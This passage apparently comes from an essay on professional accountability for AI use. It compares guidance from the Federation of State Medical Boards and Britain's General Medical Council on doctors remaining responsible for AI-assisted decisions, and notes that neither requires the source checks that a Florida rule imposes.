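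Medical regulators hold doctors responsible but say less about how to check a model's answers. The Federation of State Medical Boards (2024), which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advises in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* that doctors who use AI remain accountable for the care they give and should be able to explain why they followed or rejected a recommendation. Britain's General Medical Council likewise holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI. Neither has an equivalent of the Florida rule, under which the signer vouches for each source. A doctor who accepts a model's account of an ejection fraction is responsible for the result, but no general rule requires the doctor to open the scan report first.
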